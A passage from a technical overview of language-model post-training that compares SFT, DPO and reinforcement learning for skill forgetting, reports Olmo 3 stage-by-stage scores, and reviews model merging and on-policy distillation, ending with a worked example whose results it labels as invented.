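The type of reward may be one reason. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) study a simple classifier that can word each answer in several ways. Suppose it gives two wordings of "yes" a probability of 0.30 each and two wordings of "no" 0.20 each, so it picks "yes". If SFT teaches it to prefer one wording of "no", the probabilities of the two "no" wordings might become 0.38 and 0.02. The classifier now picks "no", although "yes" still has a total probability of 0.60. The paper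 proves that SFT can cause errors on an old task in this way even when every demonstration is correct, while a reward based only on correctness does not. An RLHF reward model often favours particular styles, such as longer or more cautious answers, so RLHF may not have this protection.

The SimPO result is a reason for caution about DPO, but training on fixed answers does not always cause heavy forgetting. In the controlled comparison by Thede and colleagues, DPO used fixed answers and still caused much less forgetting than SFT. DPO may be more sensitive than GRPO to poor settings. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tried several penalty strengths (β) for both methods on a model that adjusts sound. With a low β, DPO often broke the required output format on unfamiliar requests. GRPO did better, partly because format errors explicitly lowered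 its reward during training.

A better test would keep the preference loss and settings the same and change only the source of the answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) did this with IPO, a close relative of DPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that DPO performed about as well as GRPO when it trained on freshly generated answers. Both studies focus on performance at the trained task, so they don't establish how much other skill the models kept.

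Until someone runs that test, a developer using DPO can compare several learning rates and values of β using one of the two selection rules. This is practical because four DPO runs, excluding testing, would use less than a quarter of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning took for the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model.

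## Using the methods together in one training sequence

Developers often use several of these methods in sequence, usually SFT first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning for skills that a checker or judge can score. Merging can follow any stage.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Olmo 3 models followed this order, and Ettinger and colleagues published test scores for every stage. For the Think models, SFT ended with a merge of two runs. The table shows the scores of the 32-billion-parameter models. The last Think score comes from a run that extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps.

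| Test | Instruct: SFT / DPO / RL | Think: SFT / DPO / RL / longer RL |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 / 81.9 / 80.9 | 85.3 / 85.2 / 85.4 / 86.4 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 23.7 / 28.5 / 25.0 | 33.1 / 37.0 / 31.9 / 30.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 / 23.3 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 70.7 / 72.5 / 78.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35.4 / 49.6 / 54.7 | 75.8 / 81.9 / 83.5 / 83.3 |
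| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.7 / 87.3 / 88.8 | 83.9 / 80.6 / 89.0 / 93.8 |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) | 42.2 / 69.7 / 59.8 | 69.1 / 78.6 / 74.2 / 69.1 |
| Safety | 92.1 / 88.9 / 89.5 | 64.8 / 65.3 / 68.8 / 83.6 |

DPO improved mathematics, programming and chat in both models. It lowered the Instruct model's safety score by 3.2 points and the Think model's instruction-following score by 3.3, although another table in the same paper implies that the second drop was only 1.4. Reinforcement learning more than made up for the loss in instruction following.

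However, reinforcement learning also reversed some of DPO's gains. Factual recall fell in both of these models and in both 7-billion-parameter models. The smaller Instruct model dropped from 20.7 to 14.1, below its SFT score of 16.5. Repeated runs of this test have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Chat scores fell in three of the four models, and the large Think model's score fell back to its SFT level after the longer run.

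Training on a mixture of tasks can limit such losses. When the team used reinforcement learning only for instruction following, that skill improved but chat scores fell. A mixture that included chat, with a language model as judge, produced similar instruction following and kept chat scores high.

The team also tested whether DPO was worth including. On an early 7-billion-parameter Think model that averaged 70.3 over ten tests, further SFT on the chosen answers cut the average to 64.5, while DPO, which paired those answers with much worse ones, raised it to 72.9. In a separate test, the average was 71.9 with reinforcement learning straight after SFT, 72.7 with DPO alone and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. The results of this second test come from one round of testing, but DPO costs enough less than reinforcement learning to be worth trying first.

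*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same sequence for the previous generation. Its 32-billion-parameter model used GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.1, and the Olmo 3 team later dropped the penalty. Not every developer includes all three stages. Ettinger and colleagues note that SmolLM3, another open model, used SFT and DPO but not reinforcement learning.

### Combining specialist models

In 2026, several developers trained separate specialists from a shared checkpoint in subjects such as mathematics, programming and tool use, then combined them into one model. Weight merging can do this, but many teams now use on-policy distillation. In this method, the combined model, called the student, generates answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialist in the relevant subject assigns to their tokens. This gives the student a target for every token, whereas reinforcement learning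 often gives a whole answer a single score.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist was fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO. On-policy distillation replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, rather than a weight merge. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes combining seven, with a general SFT model as the student. The Motif team used neither task rewards nor a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the training objective did not explicitly protect skills outside the specialists' subjects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes only two specialists, one for reasoning and multi-step tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

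Some of these sequences still use merging. *InfiX-V1* (2026) merged several SFT models to create the student, then distilled specialists trained with reinforcement learning into it. The choice of algorithm may matter less than the training material. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also describes SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, but attributes essentially all its gains to better data and training environments.

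Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, compared merging and distillation under controlled conditions. They trained two sets of specialist models with reinforcement learning and measured what percentage of the specialists' gains each method preserved. The first set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the second covered three kinds of multi-step agent task. The table gives results for two Qwen3 models, with the first set before the second in each cell. The last column shows the average change in other skills, in points, across four models and both sets.

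| Method | 8 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best merge | 98.9 / 99.0 | 86.2 / 88.3 | −2.7 |
| SFT on specialists' answers | 98.2 / 99.0 | 94.7 / 98.3 | −3.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 97.9 / 99.3 | 96.9 / 96.8 | −2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 102.3 / 100.3 | 92.3 / 101.9 | −1.1 |

For the larger model, merging worked as well as distillation and took minutes on ordinary processors, plus testing time. It did worse with the smaller model. On the mixed subjects, on-policy distillation used 383 GPU-hours and SFT used 26, not counting the generation of the specialists' answers. Training on all subjects together preserved other skills best, but changing one subject's training may force the developer to retune the whole run.

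On-policy distillation had a clearer advantage in retaining skills when the specialists were larger than the student. With 8-billion-parameter specialists in agent tasks, the 1.7-billion-parameter student lost 3.3 points on other skills after on-policy distillation, compared with 14.8 after SFT. However, the student acquired only 73 per cent of the specialists' gains through distillation, compared with 99 per cent through SFT.

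Merging also becomes less effective when specialists move far from their starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined six specialists trained with large-scale SFT and reinforcement learning. A plain average preserved 24 per cent of their gains, the best merge 42 per cent and basic on-policy distillation 30 per cent. On general reasoning, the plain average scored 74.4, slightly below the starting model's 75.3.

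The paper's own method started distillation from the plain average and preserved 97 per cent of the specialists' gains. These percentages make the practical difference look larger than it is, because the specialists were on average only 3.6 points better than the starting model. The best merge and the full method were about 2 points apart.

Averaging made distillation easier because it brought the student's likely next words closer to those of the specialists. On general reasoning, the overlap between the student's 32 most likely tokens and the specialists' rose from 69 to 75 per cent. The student then trained mainly on prompts that a specialist handled better than the starting model. The starting model already handled about a sixth of the new prompts well, and for these the teacher was a frozen copy of the merged model, to limit drift. After 164 updates, the team averaged in any specialist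 for which the student had recovered less than half of the gains, then trained for another 10 updates.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *No Pain, More Gain*, also start distillation from an average. During training, they add more of a specialist's weight changes if the student is still behind in that specialist's subject. In tests by Liang, Qu and colleagues, this method preserved 80 per cent of the gains.

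*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) removes the training. It calculates weights for each layer that bring the layer's outputs as close as possible to those of the specialists on a few hundred of their own answers. For a layer with one weight, the solution is the average of the specialists' weights, each weighted by its mean squared input. If two specialists have weights of 0.20 and 0.30 and mean squared inputs of 9 and 1, the merged weight is (9 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.30)/10, or 0.21. The paper's merged model was more accurate on average than either specialist, but the method requires specialists that share a base model.

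### Merging during alignment

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, used merging to balance different preferences without training a new model for every balance. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a separate copy of the SFT model with reinforcement learning for each reward, such as the completeness or factual accuracy of a summary.
2. Average the trained models using several sets of coefficients.
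3. Test the averages on new prompts and choose the one with the desired balance.

With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the weight-averaged models came close to models trained directly on weighted combinations of the rewards. A developer who wants eleven balances of two rewards therefore needs two training runs instead of eleven. The language experiments measured only rewards, so they do not show how much general skill survived.

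Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, tried to reduce forgetting by merging at three points in each training cycle:

1. Run reinforcement learning twice from the same model, with the prompts in a different order. In each run, apply the KL penalty to the distance from a moving average of the model's own weights instead of the distance from the SFT model.
2. Merge the two trained models by applying SLERP to their changes from the starting model.
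3. Move the merged model back towards the start, keeping 30 per cent of the change, and use the result to begin the next cycle.

At the usual setting, every training step replaces 1 per cent of the moving average with the current model. The SFT model makes up 37 per cent of the average after 100 steps but less than 1 per cent after 500, so the penalty gradually allows the model to move further from its starting point. The changes from the two runs were nearly at right angles, so SLERP kept about 71 per cent of each, compared with 50 per cent for a plain average. Moving the merged model back towards the starting point then reduced the 71 per cent to 21 per cent.

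The merged models achieved higher rewards than ordinary reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. After three cycles, WARP scored 57.6 on broad knowledge and 66.8 on school mathematics, compared with 56.4 and 55.6 for the released Gemma 7B 1.1 chat model. These scores do not measure how much skill WARP retained, because Gemma 1.1 was not its starting model. A model can also stay close to the SFT model on chat prompts and still lose other skills. Three cycles took 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as a single 9,000-step run, and further cycles brought no clear improvement.

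*Model Soup for Better RLHF* uses merging more simply, averaging two SFT models to make PPO's reference model. The trained model could move further from this reference without becoming unstable, and it earned higher rewards than a model trained with standard PPO. The distillation methods from 2026 also combine merging with further training, but they use specialist models as teachers instead of a reward model.

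Lu and colleagues merge at every update. They mainly tested their method, OnDARE, with DPO:

1. Calculate the usual DPO update.
2. Randomly drop entries from both this update and the SFT change, which is the difference between the SFT model and the pre-trained model.
3. Add (1 − α) times the remaining update and α times the remaining SFT change to the model.

Each update therefore also moves the model slightly further in the direction that SFT moved it earlier. The weight α has to be tiny. In one test, average skill was highest at α = 0.0000005, and large values made training unstable.

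The table shows average general skill out of 100, followed by a chat score out of 10.

| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO, then plain average | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 41.8 / 4.37 | 41.8 / 4.59 | 42.0 / 4.56 | 42.3 / 4.83 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 57.3 / 6.97 | 58.4 / 7.18 | 58.2 / 6.90 | 59.5 / 7.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.7 / 7.97 | 58.0 / 8.04 | 56.8 / 8.15 | 59.3 / 8.23 |

OnDARE had the highest scores on both measures for all three models. But ordinary DPO had not lowered average skill, so there was little overall loss to prevent. For the two larger models, more than half of OnDARE's improvement in general skill came from a test of unwanted switching between languages. Llama scored 1.3 points lower in programming with OnDARE than with ordinary DPO.

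When the team merged less often, chat scores fell towards those of ordinary training, while general skill changed less. Frequent merging therefore seems to help alignment more than retention. The method requires keeping the SFT change in memory, and it works with LoRA only if the SFT model used LoRA too.

### Merging models aligned by different methods

Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, trained copies of a 12-billion-parameter Polish model with DPO, KTO and ORPO, then merged them in pairs. A larger model judged the models' answers to 181 prompts against human-written ones. The table shows how many points each equal-weight merge scored above or below the average of its two parents across seven measures, including safety, accuracy and conciseness.

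| Models merged | Plain average | SLERP |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO and DPO | −5.7 | +1.4 |
| ORPO and KTO | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| DPO and KTO | −4.8 | −0.8 |
| Two runs of the same method | −1.1 to +1.1 | −1.6 to +0.8 |

The paper concludes that plain averaging works no worse for models trained by different methods than for models trained by the same method, but two of the three combinations did worse. Proactivity fell most in these two, by about 20 points, while safety hardly changed. SLERP gave better results, but the merged models did not work at all until the team switched to plain averaging for the layer-normalisation parameters.

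The gains from merging with SLERP are small, given that a single prompt accounts for about 0.6 points on each measure. The experiment included no RLHF model and no standard tests of general skill. These results give developers little reason to train a model by two methods just to merge the resulting models.

### A worked sequence for a small team

Suppose a small team has an 8-billion-parameter pre-trained model, preference pairs and mathematics problems with checkable answers. The team decides in advance that people should prefer the final model's answers to the SFT model's at least 62 per cent of the time, and that no skill should fall more than 2 points below its SFT score. It tests the SFT model twice to measure the noise.

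| Stage | Checkpoints to save | Most important tests | When to try a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The best two runs | All general skills, answer format and refusals | Both runs are good but have different strengths |
| DPO | One every quarter of the run | Instruction following, chat, refusals and long answers | Alignment is good enough but a skill has fallen too far |
| Reinforcement learning | One every 100 steps | Factual recall, chat, refusals and the target skill | A late checkpoint has a valuable gain but fails another limit |

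The team should keep the chosen SFT model throughout, because it is the baseline for every test, the reference model for DPO and one of the models to combine in a later merge. The full state needed to resume training takes about six times as much space as a 16-bit copy of the model, so the team could save that state only for the latest checkpoint.

The table gives invented results for the rest of the sequence.

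| Model | Preferred to SFT (%) | Factual recall | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50 | 30 | 60 | 78 |
| DPO, three quarters complete | 63 | 31 | 62 | 75 |
| DPO, complete | 66 | 31 | 63 | 73.5 |
| Complete DPO merged with SFT, a = 0.75 | 63 | 31 | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| Merged model after 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 64 | 29.5 | 69 | 78 |
| Merged model after 400 steps | 61 | 27 | 71 | 79 |

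The complete DPO model fails the limit for instruction following. If it had passed every test, the team would not have needed a merge. The merge passes and keeps 1.5 points more of that skill than the earlier checkpoint with the same preference rate, so the team should keep the merge if this difference is larger than the noise.

The team can stop here if its product does not need better mathematics. Otherwise, it can start reinforcement learning from the merged model, adding some chat prompts and a judge to the training. By step 400, mathematics is still improving, but factual recall and the preference rate have both fallen below their minimums. If a repeat test confirms this, the team should stop training and return to the step-200 checkpoint. A merge of the step-400 model with the model from before reinforcement learning is worth using only if it beats that checkpoint.

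The selected model still needs the complete skill and safety tests, including new questions. If it fails, the team can return to the merged DPO model and run the same tests on it.
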